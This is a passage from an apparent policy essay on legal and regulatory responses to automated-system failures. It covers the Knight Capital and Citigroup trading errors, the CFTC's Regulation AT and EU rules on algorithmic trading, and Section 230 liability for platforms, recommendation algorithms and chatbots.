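Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

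The certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 did not help either. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, and all believed the firm was compliant. Correct wording would probably have made no difference, because the chief executive was relying on reviews that had never covered the weak point.

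Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant. The SEC (2013) described the case, which it brought after the harm had happened, as its first enforcement action under the rule, which was meant to prevent such harm.

The penalty was under 3 per cent of what Knight had already lost. Some other traders got worse prices that morning and others got better ones, but Knight itself bore a huge loss. It already had a strong financial reason to prevent such errors, so weak incentives were not the main problem and a larger fine would have added little. Knight needed someone to check the eighth server, and the SEC thought a simple written procedure for doing so could have prevented the episode.

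In 2014 the SEC also adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), a separate rule for the market's shared infrastructure. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and large private trading venues to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious disruptions to the SEC. It generally does not cover brokers, so it would not have applied to SMARS. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

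### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Knight had no effective check on orders as they left the firm. Citigroup's London trading business had several layers of checks in 2022, and its failure is better evidence of how well warnings work when staff can dismiss them.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

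The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of minus one and displayed a value of minus 58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some warnings were for hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were for soft blocks, which a trader can. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket was far above $100 million, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the system could not find the value. The trader could have cancelled everything, but instead overrode all the soft warnings with a single click. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders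 as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

By then the hard blocks had removed $248 billion of orders. The next system rejected another $7 billion, and its automatic controls suspended $163 billion more after trading had begun. About $25 billion remained free to trade. A program fed these orders into the market gradually, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the basket 14 minutes after placing it. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

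Automatic controls therefore stopped more than 90 per cent of the mistaken order, while none of it was stopped by warnings that a trader could dismiss. The London desk lacked the most useful hard block, a limit on the value of a whole basket, until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the accident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013.

Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order was placed. Staff had weakened it in March 2020 by raising the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the new threshold over the next two years. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which is American guidance, addresses this weakness by advising firms to keep evidence of why they continue to use each setting.

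Human monitoring also failed, as the warnings had. Because of staff leave, the team that normally watched these orders had handed monitoring to another desk eight minutes before the mistake. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Its staff telephoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team emailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

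The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200. In its *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of large financial firms, fined the bank another £33,880,000. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA, describes this as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Together the fines exceeded the bank's trading loss, so they were far larger relative to the loss than the SEC's penalty against Knight. As with Knight, regulators penalised the firm after the event for lacking a safeguard it already understood.

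### Regulation AT, the road not taken

The CFTC considered stricter rules for futures. It asked for views in 2013, after the Knight failure, and in December 2015 its commissioners unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT).

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes three contentious parts of the plan. Some firms that traded only with their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Trading firms, the brokers that handled their orders and the exchanges would have had to install prescribed types of control. Registered firms would also have had to give the CFTC the source code of their trading programs on request. The agency would not have needed a subpoena, which the recipient can challenge in court.

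Firms and trade associations objected strongly, arguing that three layers of controls would overlap, that the requirements were too rigid and that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. They particularly disliked the source code provision, understandably, since a trading firm's code is often its most valuable secret. In November 2016 the CFTC cut the three layers to two and modified the source code provision, but this did not satisfy the critics.

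In June 2020 the commission withdrew the proposal by three votes to two. Its chair, Heath Tarbert, argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would have stayed fixed while trading changed. He also thought that exchanges understood the risks of electronic trading better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz argued that firms and exchanges were already addressing many, if not all, of the risks out of self-interest, and that taking source code without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional.

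In place of Regulation AT, the CFTC adopted three short principles in *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. They must also apply pre-trade controls to every electronic order and promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. These duties bind exchanges directly, and trading firms only through the exchanges' own rules. According to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), the plan drew on extensive discussions with members of FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

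Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against both the withdrawal and the principles. He complained that the principles were only three sentences long and required nothing exchanges were not already doing. The CFTC believed that exchanges were already addressing "most, if not all" of the risks. Behnam also thought the vague wording was dangerous for the industry, because after the next accident the commission could decide that the principles had required more all along.

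Dan Berkovitz, the other dissenter on the withdrawal, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest worth keeping. He pointed out that the CFTC already had a broadly worded rule requiring exchanges to control the risk of disruption, and reasoned that if this rule needed clarifying for electronic trading, broad wording had not been enough. He still voted for the final principles, calling them an "incremental step" in his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (Berkovitz, 2020). The principles passed four to one in December 2020, with Behnam dissenting, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020).

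In the autumn of 2019, activity in one interest-rate future reportedly produced ten times the usual volume of data. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam saw the surge as a disruption that compulsory message limits could have prevented. A supporter of the principles could answer that the exchange had dealt with it without being told to.

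Knight's experience counts against Quintenz's faith in incentives, since few firms have had a stronger reason to get their controls right. It also weakens Tarbert's point about obsolescence, at least for basic safeguards. In 2022 Citigroup lacked a type of block that its New York office had installed nine years earlier, and that block would still have worked.

The critics of Regulation AT had a stronger argument about source code. Knight's new program worked properly on the seven servers that had it, and a regulator who read that code would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in what was installed on the eighth server. Registration is harder to judge. It would have given the CFTC direct authority over firms that it now reaches mainly through the exchanges, but Knight and Citigroup were already supervised, and their supervisors did not find the weaknesses in time.

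### What European law requires

The European Union took an approach closer to the one the CFTC rejected. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has applied since January 2018. RTS 6, a technical standard under that law, sets out in detail how firms must control algorithmic trading. Britain kept the standard when it left the EU.

Under RTS 6, a firm must test an algorithm before using it and again after any material change. Some tests check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems, and others check how it behaves in a disorderly market. The firm's systems must also be able to handle twice their highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months.

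Once the algorithm is running, RTS 6 requires pre-trade limits on an order's price, value and number of units, on the number of messages sent and on how often a strategy can repeat itself automatically. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the trading as it happens.

The firm also needs a kill function, which can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Knight's staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and a kill function with clear instructions would have helped them. But somebody has to decide to use it, and it cannot reverse completed trades. Citigroup's trader noticed a problem at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket and did not succeed until 9:10.

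Every year the firm must assess its own compliance and write a validation report. Its risk managers lead the work, internal auditors review it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. This demands more than a chief executive's signature, but it still depends on people inside the firm knowing what to check.

RTS 6 partly tests Tarbert's prediction that a fixed list of controls would go out of date. Its list has aged reasonably well so far, perhaps because it names types of control and lets firms choose the numbers. In 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, still expected firms to use all five in principle. The vaguer parts of the standard have caused more trouble. For example, RTS 6 requires firms to test each trading "strategy" but does not define the word. Some firms lumped many activities together as one strategy,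 while others claimed to have thousands.

### ESMA's 2026 briefing

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, issued on 26 February 2026, tries to settle such questions. It followed a review of pre-trade controls prompted by the 2022 crash in Nordic markets, which was part of the Citigroup episode. The review found that most firms had these controls but used them in very different ways and not always robustly. The briefing is not binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

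ESMA regards hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft blocks as well. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. Traders must also be unable to avoid a hard block by splitting the order, and any change to the limit should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step to dismiss the warning, such as entering the order again. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click, and retyping the order would have given the trader another chance to notice the wrong field.

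Another passage addresses what went wrong at Knight. Firms that split parent orders into child orders should apply limits to both and check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program sends orders for 100 at a time, each order looks harmless on its own, but a check on the running total would block the eleventh.

Deciding when to retest is harder for systems that keep adapting, a problem that regulators of learning medical software also face. ESMA treats a change as material if it may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the law, and lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. But it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It tells firms to manage this risk but does not prescribe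 a method. Suppose a firm retests only when an adjustment alters the typical order size by more than 10 per cent, and its program raises that size by 3 per cent a week. No single adjustment triggers a test, yet after six months the typical order has more than doubled. The firm could avoid this by comparing the program with the last version it tested instead of with last week's.

In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which is one way to catch gradual drift. Other firms had not clearly documented a definition. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and their self-assessments were generally better than those the FCA had seen in 2018. But some firms had skipped parts of RTS 6, tested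 against too narrow a range of market conditions or employed compliance staff who knew too little about the algorithms to challenge them.

The findings on basic controls are encouraging, but the FCA reviewed only ten firms and relied mainly on their documents, a data request and meetings. Knight's own reviewers had also been satisfied with its paperwork. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal assurances about meeting the requirements.

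The FCA found that firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and that some did not properly understand how the supplier had developed the product. ESMA holds that a firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for an algorithm it buys or outsources. The firm can require the supplier by contract to meet technical requirements that the firm cannot meet itself, but it must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Making the firm responsible lets regulators hold it to account and gives it a reason to demand information from suppliers, but a small firm may still lack the expertise to understand that information.

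ESMA also considers trading signals from newer AI methods, including neural networks and generative AI. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI. In the arrangement ESMA describes, an AI model produces a signal, such as a prediction that a share will rise, and a conventional program turns it into orders, often without human involvement. Some of these models are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, so even thorough testing may not reveal everything they can produce.

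ESMA therefore tells firms to set their pre-trade controls for the full range of possible signals. This is practical because a limit on orders works even if nobody understands the model behind them. If the maximum is $1 million, the system will block an order for $5 million whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the amount. Such a limit will not stop a program that does harm through many orders of ordinary size, as high-frequency traders' programs did in the flash crash. Limits on repeated trading may catch some of that behaviour, but firms depend on real-time monitoring to catch much of the rest, and that monitoring failed at both Knight and Citigroup.

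## Internet platforms and the immunity of 1996

European regulators hold a trading firm responsible for its algorithm even when another company wrote it. In 1996 the US Congress did roughly the opposite for the internet, relieving intermediaries (services that carry, host or recommend material supplied by others) of most legal responsibility for what their users post. While regulators responded to the trading failures by adding duties, Congress removed one because a court had applied old law in a way that penalised an online service for trying to keep its message boards civil.

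### Publishers, distributors and carriers

The old law was mainly the law of defamation, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. American courts sorted businesses that passed on other people's words into three groups. A publisher, such as a newspaper, could be liable for a libel in a reader's letter even without proof that the editor had noticed it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. A carrier, such as a telephone company, had no control over what callers said and was generally not liable.

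The lenient rule for distributors also had constitutional support. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because the city's ordinance applied even to sellers who did not know what was in the book. A bookseller under such a law would stock only what he had read, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

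These categories worked because control and knowledge usually went together. An editor who can cut a sentence has normally read it, while a newsvendor has neither read the magazines nor had a chance to change them. The owner of an online message board can delete any message, like an editor, but has not read most of them. Users can see a message as soon as its author posts it. Prodigy, one of the largest online services of the early 1990s, received 60,000 messages a day. Reading them at one minute each would have taken 125 people working eight-hour shifts every day, and a minute is rarely long enough to find out whether an accusation is true.

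### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe, a rival of Prodigy, offered its subscribers more than 150 discussion forums. One of them carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. In April 1990 Rumorville allegedly called a new competitor a "start-up scam", and the competitor's owners sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's publisher. According to the decision in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 1991), CompuServe had no contract with the publisher and no opportunity to read an issue before it went online. CompuServe also said that it had received no complaints about the newsletter before the lawsuit.

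The court treated CompuServe as a distributor and dismissed the claims against it. The Digital Media Law Project's *Cubby v. Compuserve* (2007) quotes the central comparison, that CompuServe had "no more editorial control over such a publication than does a public library". But the ruling protected CompuServe only because it did not know about the statements. If the competitor had complained before suing and CompuServe had done nothing, CompuServe might have lost.

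Prodigy had about two million subscribers and marketed itself as a service for families. A user of its Money Talk board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont and its president, Daniel Porush, of criminal fraud, and they sued Prodigy. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher (Ain 1995). The judge reasoned that Prodigy had told the public it controlled what appeared on its boards, and that it had exercised this control through screening software and "Board Leaders" who enforced its guidelines (quoted in Groendahl 1996).

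The software looked for offensive language and could not determine whether a brokerage was honest. Yet by using it, Prodigy became liable for an accusation of fraud that nobody at the company had assessed. The safest policy was to delete nothing, not even offensive language, because a service that did so would have kept the protection of a distributor.

The two companies differed less sharply than later accounts suggest. An outside company moderated CompuServe's forum under a contract to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control the contents" according to CompuServe's standards. Prodigy had also tried to distance itself from its Board Leaders, with a contract stating that they were not its agents. But after examining how closely Prodigy directed them, Ain ruled that the leader of Money Talk was its agent.

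Ain anticipated the objection that his ruling would lead services to stop moderating, and replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the extra legal risk. Whether customers would pay enough depends on how often users defame people. Prodigy received about 22 million messages a year. If one in a million had led to a claim costing $100,000, the claims would have cost about $2.2 million a year, or little more than a dollar per subscriber. At one in ten thousand, they would have cost about $110 per subscriber. Prodigy had no good way of knowing which figure was closer, and a free service could not have covered the risk through subscription fees.

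Prodigy settled in September 1995 with a written apology. It claimed that no money had changed hands, according to the online magazine The Ethical Spectacle. Porush pleaded guilty to financial crimes in 1999. Stratton Oakmont had used defamation law against a critic who was largely right, and a host that faces liability for its users' posts has little reason to check whether the criticism a complainant objects to is accurate.

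### What Congress enacted

The New York trial judge's ruling alarmed two members of the House, the Republican Christopher Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, even though it bound no other court. They also opposed a Senate bill by James Exon that would have made it a crime to post "indecent" material where children could see it. Cox recalls in *Section 230*, his later history of the law, that he used both CompuServe and Prodigy and valued Prodigy's moderation. He and Wyden wanted services and parents to filter such material, rather than leave it to federal prosecutors as Exon's bill would have done.

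The House adopted their amendment by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. Congress then put both proposals into the same statute, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions the following year, but the Cox-Wyden amendment survived as Section 230.

Section 230 is headed *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, and its main provisions are in subsection (c). Under paragraph (c)(1), courts may not treat an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the material. The paragraph therefore protects a newspaper's website against suits over readers' comments but not over its own articles. A host that helps write a user's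 post can lose its protection for that post.

Under paragraph (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. The paragraph also covers companies that supply filtering tools.

Congress left some claims outside the immunity. Federal prosecutors can still bring criminal charges, and copyright owners can still sue. In 2018 Congress passed a law known as FOSTA, which added an exception for certain cases involving sex trafficking and prostitution.

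According to Cox, the basic principle was that people should answer for what they create, and services should answer for users' material only if they take part in creating it. He thought it unreasonable to expect a service to screen everything. But neither paragraph mentions notice or knowledge, so courts still had to decide whether a service is liable when it leaves up a harmful post after being told about it.

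### Zeran and the question of notice

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on a message board run by America Online (AOL). It offered T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at a number in Seattle. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. He used it for the business he ran from home, so he could not change it. Zeran called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the message. Similar advertisements kept appearing, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. After an Oklahoma City radio announcer read out the message and urged listeners to call, many of them threatened Zeran.

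Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen for new ones. He argued that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher but left it liable as a distributor, which had to act once it knew that a statement was defamatory. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected this argument. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that defamation law treats distributors as one kind of publisher, since anyone who takes part in spreading a statement "publishes" it. He also reasoned that a service that receives a complaint makes a publisher's decision when it chooses whether to keep, edit or withdraw the message, and that Section 230 bars suits over such decisions.

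Wilkinson also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of the law. A service would have to investigate each complaint quickly and judge whether the message was unlawful. Since it could be liable for keeping a message but not for deleting one, it would tend to delete whatever people complained about. Complaining was free, so anyone who disliked a message could use a complaint to try to get it removed. Liability after notice would also discourage services from screening their own boards, because screening would alert them to more doubtful messages for which they could be liable.

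His point about deletion is strong, and Stratton Oakmont is a good example of the kind of complainant he had in mind. His point about screening is weaker, because Congress could have made services liable for ignoring outside complaints but not for failing to act on what they learned from their own checks.

Notice liability might not have helped Zeran much either. Patrick Carome, who represented AOL, says in ITIF's *A Brief History of Section 230, With Patrick Carome* that the company was taking the messages down while their author kept opening new accounts. Carome is not a neutral source, and the court had to assume that Zeran's allegation of unreasonable delay was true. But if Carome is right, AOL could have met a duty to remove each message promptly and the calls would still have continued. Zeran needed AOL to prevent new messages, which is a much heavier duty, or he needed someone to identify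 the author, which nobody has ever done.

Critics think Wilkinson read too much into the word "publisher." *Zeran v. AOL*, a commentary published by FindLaw, accuses him of going well beyond the statute and its history. In defamation law, "publisher" can mean anyone who passes a statement on, or only newspapers and the like. The Prodigy ruling used the narrower meaning, because Ain had reclassified Prodigy from a distributor to a publisher. To undo that, Congress needed only to make moderating services distributors again. They would then have kept a bookshop's ordinary duties, including the duty to act when they knew of defamatory material.

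The structure of the section gives this reading some support. Free Press Action (2022), an advocacy group, argued in a brief to the Supreme Court that Congress gave services complete protection for taking material down, in (c)(2), and more limited protection for leaving it up, in (c)(1). If (c)(1) already barred suits over any decision to publish or withdraw a message, most of (c)(2) would seem unnecessary. Defenders of *Zeran* can answer that (c)(2) still covers cases that (c)(1) does not, such as when a service removes material it helped to create.

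The narrow reading probably fits the problem that Cox and Wyden wanted to solve a little better, while Wilkinson's fits the statute's findings, in which Congress praised an internet with "a minimum of government regulation". Other courts overwhelmingly followed him. Carome adds that a congressional committee endorsed the decision a few years later, although a later committee's view is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. Justice Clarence Thomas reopened the question in 2020 by suggesting that courts had been wrong to abolish distributor liability.

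### One false post under three laws

Within five years of the Prodigy ruling, legislators had written three different rules on how notice affects a platform's liability. Suppose a user of a local forum falsely writes that a named plumber steals from his customers. The plumber is losing work, and he reports the post to the forum's owner.

Under Section 230 the site's owner can ignore the plumber's complaint without even reading it. If the owner deletes the post, its author has no good claim against the owner either. The plumber can sue the author, but the author may be anonymous or have no money, and even winning may not get the post removed. In 2018 the California Supreme Court overturned an order requiring the review site Yelp to remove reviews that a trial court had found defamatory. The lead opinion relied on Section 230.

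Congress chose notice and takedown for copyright in 1998. Under this kind of scheme, a host keeps its legal protection if it removes unlawful material once told of it. The plumber could use this law only to remove his own copyrighted material from the post, such as a photograph he had taken. If Congress had extended the procedure to defamation, he would send a signed notice identifying the post. The forum's owner would remove it promptly and tell the author, who could object in a counter-notice. If the author did, the owner would put the post back after 10 to 14 working days unless the plumber had gone to court. The owner would never have to decide who was telling the truth. An owner who ignored the notice would not automatically be liable, but would lose the special protection and have to rely on ordinary law.

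The European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave hosts conditional protection for almost every kind of unlawful material, including defamation. A host was protected if it did not know of the illegal content, or if it acted promptly once it did. Governments could not require it to monitor everything its users posted, although a court could order it to remove a particular item. The directive did not give the author a right to reply or set a standard form of notice, so the forum's owner had to judge whether the plumber's complaint counted as knowledge. A bare denial from the plumber might not be enough, but a court judgment against the author would be. The EU later kept this rule in the Digital Services Act and added procedures.

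A host that may be liable after a complaint has a strong reason to delete the post without checking the complaint. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing the post costs the forum's owner $1 in lost advertising, while wrongly leaving it up would cost $50,000. On average, the owner saves money by deleting unless the chance that the complaint is sound is below one in 50,000. Paying a lawyer $300 to check would cost far more than the $1 lost by deleting. Under Section 230, the owner saves $1 by leaving the post up, because the owner isn't liable for the plumber's losses. An owner may still delete the post out of decency, or because users leave a forum full of libels, but faces no legal pressure to do so.

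### Lawful speech removed, harm left unremedied

The Ethical Spectacle predicted in the 1990s that hosts would settle most complaints by deleting the user's material. A small Dutch experiment in 2004 supported this prediction. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on websites at ten internet providers, then complained to them while posing as the copyright holder. Seven removed it. In the United States, Jennifer Urban and two colleagues examined a large sample of copyright notices in 2016 and judged nearly 30 per cent to be of questionable validity. Most of the sample consisted of automated requests to Google's search engine, and a questionable notice is not always wrong, so the figure does not measure how much lawful material was removed. Still, it suggests that a host that trusts every notice will make many mistakes.

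In 2018, FOSTA created an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking. In a 2026 defence of the immunity, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that services responded by removing sex education and conversations in which sex workers warned each other about dangerous clients. Some sites closed. Yet prosecutors have rarely used the law, and by Cato's account nobody has won damages from a platform under it. Services seem to have reacted more to the possibility of liability than to actual cases. Cato opposes narrowing Section 230 on principle, and it does not estimate how much trafficking the removals may have prevented.

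The harm that immunity leaves without a remedy is even harder to count. Goldman (2026), in *Reflections on Section 230's Past, Present, and Future on Its 30th Anniversary*, notes that more than 1,700 cases have cited the section and that it has deterred many more. He counts this deterrence as a benefit because he expects most such suits would be meritless. But courts usually dismiss Section 230 cases before hearing evidence, and nobody investigates a suit that a lawyer advised against bringing. The record therefore cannot show how many of the missing claimants were victims of falsehoods, like Zeran, rather than targets of accurate criticism, like Stratton Oakmont.

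Backpage, a classified advertising site, is the best-known case of immunity reaching too far. Its adult section often carried advertisements for sex trafficking, including of children, and staff edited advertisements to hide their illegality. Courts at first held that Section 230 protected the company, sometimes with open regret. Cox himself thinks some courts have protected sites that seemed complicit in crime, and says Congress never intended this. Later rulings treated Backpage's editing as a contribution to the content. Section 230 had never restrained federal prosecutors, who won convictions in 2023 against people who had run the site, years after the first rulings in its favor.

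Seltzer (2005), in the course notes *Internet Law 2005*, asked students why the law might treat copyright and defamation differently. One good reason is that hosts can check some complaints much more easily than others. Software can compare an uploaded film with a copy supplied by the studio, but nothing in the post about the plumber shows whether he steals. The case for immunity is therefore strongest for defamation, where it began, and weaker for material that a host can recognise as unlawful on sight. Congress moved in this direction in 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images published without consent. Cato objects that the act has no penalty for false reports. Copyright law penalises people who knowingly misrepresent their claims, and Congress could have copied that provision.

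### Did immunity make the industry possible?

Defenders of Section 230 often credit it with creating the American internet industry. Their best argument concerns the cost of being sued. Cato cites estimates that getting a case dismissed early costs $15,000 to $40,000, while fighting it through trial costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Facing the higher cost, a small company may settle a case it would have won, or delete a user's post to avoid being sued. Goldman argues that early dismissal matters more than any difference in who finally wins. The savings would also explain why immunity might help new companies more than giants. According to *Section 230 at 30* (LaCasse, 2026), Daphne Keller of Stanford University told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that today's largest companies could survive the legal uncertainty that would follow repeal, but that their smaller rivals could not.

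The numerical evidence is thin. Cato relies on a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, a technology writer and long-standing supporter of the law. He found that 28 per cent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with just under 8 per cent of digital music start-ups, which operated under the stricter copyright regime. But music services must also buy licences from a few powerful record companies, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

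Comparing countries is not much easier. The United States produced more large internet companies than Europe, where protection was conditional, but it also had more venture capital and a huge market with one main language. Conditional liability did not make large platforms impossible, since YouTube grew under notice and takedown for copyright, the claim it was most likely to face, and American platforms ran profitable businesses in Europe under the directive. It may, however, have stopped smaller platforms before they became known.

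The timing also weakens the strongest version of the claim, that the industry owes its existence to Section 230. AOL had millions of subscribers before anyone knew what the law meant, and Goldman recalls that its scope became clear only with the *Zeran* rulings of 1997. Google and Facebook did come later. Cato also argues, to show that the law is no special favour to technology companies, that courts had been relaxing liability for passing on other people's words since the 1930s. If courts would have ended up in much the same place without Congress, Section 230 mainly saved time and legal fees. That is a smaller claim, though the savings may have mattered a great deal to young companies.

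Critics reply that whatever the law did for a young industry, it now removes the incentive to prevent harm. As Shavell's analysis showed earlier, liability works badly when the person responsible cannot pay or is hard to trace. Many anonymous authors fit that description, while the host has money and can delete the post. At the Senate hearing, Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said that companies know about the harm but would lose money by dealing with it, and asked why they would bother while federal law protects them. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, describes the original problem as the narrow one of whether platforms could moderate without becoming publishers. Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the senators that in one view, Section 230 went wrong because it "froze answers in place". On that view, judges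 deciding ordinary negligence cases would have worked out over thirty years what a careful host should do, but *Zeran* prevented them from starting.

That is a serious cost of early immunity. Cox and Wyden answer the charge that their law is out of date by pointing out that users now post far more than in 1996, so it is even less realistic to expect a service to check everything. This is a good argument against a duty to monitor, but a less convincing one against a duty to respond to a specific complaint, because the largest companies now employ tens of thousands of people to review posts.

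Critics of the immunity have gained political ground. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *US lawmakers use Section 230 anniversary to push for its repeal* that members of Congress marked the anniversary by promoting a bill to end the immunity within two years. That summer, the California Assembly considered a bipartisan resolution in support. Supporters hope that a deadline would force the companies to negotiate a narrower law, but if the talks failed, the uncertainty of 1995 would return, with far more posts online. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate hearing, opposed full repeal because he expected platforms to respond by removing more speech. Keller told the same hearing that the law was "not sacrosanct" but that she had yet to see a better option, according to Tech Policy Press.

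Courts are meanwhile narrowing the protection themselves, partly in suits over recommendation algorithms and product design. On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court in California ruled that Section 230 gives companies a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued. If a judge refuses to dismiss a case, a company with only a defence normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal, and pay for it in the meantime, whereas immunity from suit would usually let it appeal at once. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a running series on the website Techdirt, regard the ruling as removing the part of the law that mattered most, but this is somewhat overstated, since judges can still dismiss a weak case early.

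## Recommendation algorithms and chatbots under laws written for message boards

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another". In 1996 readers could usually tell who had provided what, because users wrote the messages and a board displayed them. Services have since begun to choose which posts each person sees and, more recently, to write text themselves.

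### From displaying posts to writing them

A modern feed typically ranks posts with a model trained on users' past behaviour. For each post, the model estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it or keep watching. The company sets a weight for each reaction, and the software multiplies each estimate by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a like counts for 1 and a reply for 20. A calm post has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.24. An angry post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.30 and appears first. If the company cuts the value of a reply to 5, the calm post scores 0.21 and the angry one 0.15, so the calm post appears first.

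Other people wrote both posts and no employee chose either, but the company's weights determined which one the user saw first. The model also keeps learning from new reactions, so the feed adapts. Companies have added features of their own, such as videos that start automatically and pages that never end.

A chatbot runs on a language model, which builds a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next word or part of a word. The model learned its patterns from text that other people wrote, and the user's question shapes the answer, but often nobody has written that answer before. The phrase "provided by another" describes a ranked post fairly well, the ranking itself much less well, and a newly generated sentence hardly at all.

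Neither the text of Section 230 nor its legislative history mentions liability for recommendation algorithms. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, notes that these algorithms existed in 1996 but were far less important than they are now.

### Menus and speed filters

Courts first faced the problem with Roommates.com, whose software was much simpler than a learned model. The site matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To join, users had to pick answers from menus about their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and the site used the answers to filter searches and emails. Fair housing groups sued it for discrimination.

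In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Section 230 did not protect the site's questions or filtering. The site had required users to answer the questions and then used their answers to steer people away from homes, so it had helped develop whatever was unlawful. It kept its immunity for a comments box where users wrote what they liked. The test was whether a service contributes materially to what makes content unlawful. An ordinary search engine does not do so merely because somebody uses it to look for a white flatmate.

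Roommates.com still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that federal housing law does not govern whom people choose to share a home with. Even when a company loses its immunity, plaintiffs have to prove that it broke the law.

Companies also kept their legal protection for most recommendation systems under the 2008 test. A model that promotes whatever gets reactions applies the same formula to lawful and unlawful posts, so a company can call it a neutral tool. In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York went further in *Force v. Facebook*, ruling that matching users with material they may like is part of a publisher's ordinary work.

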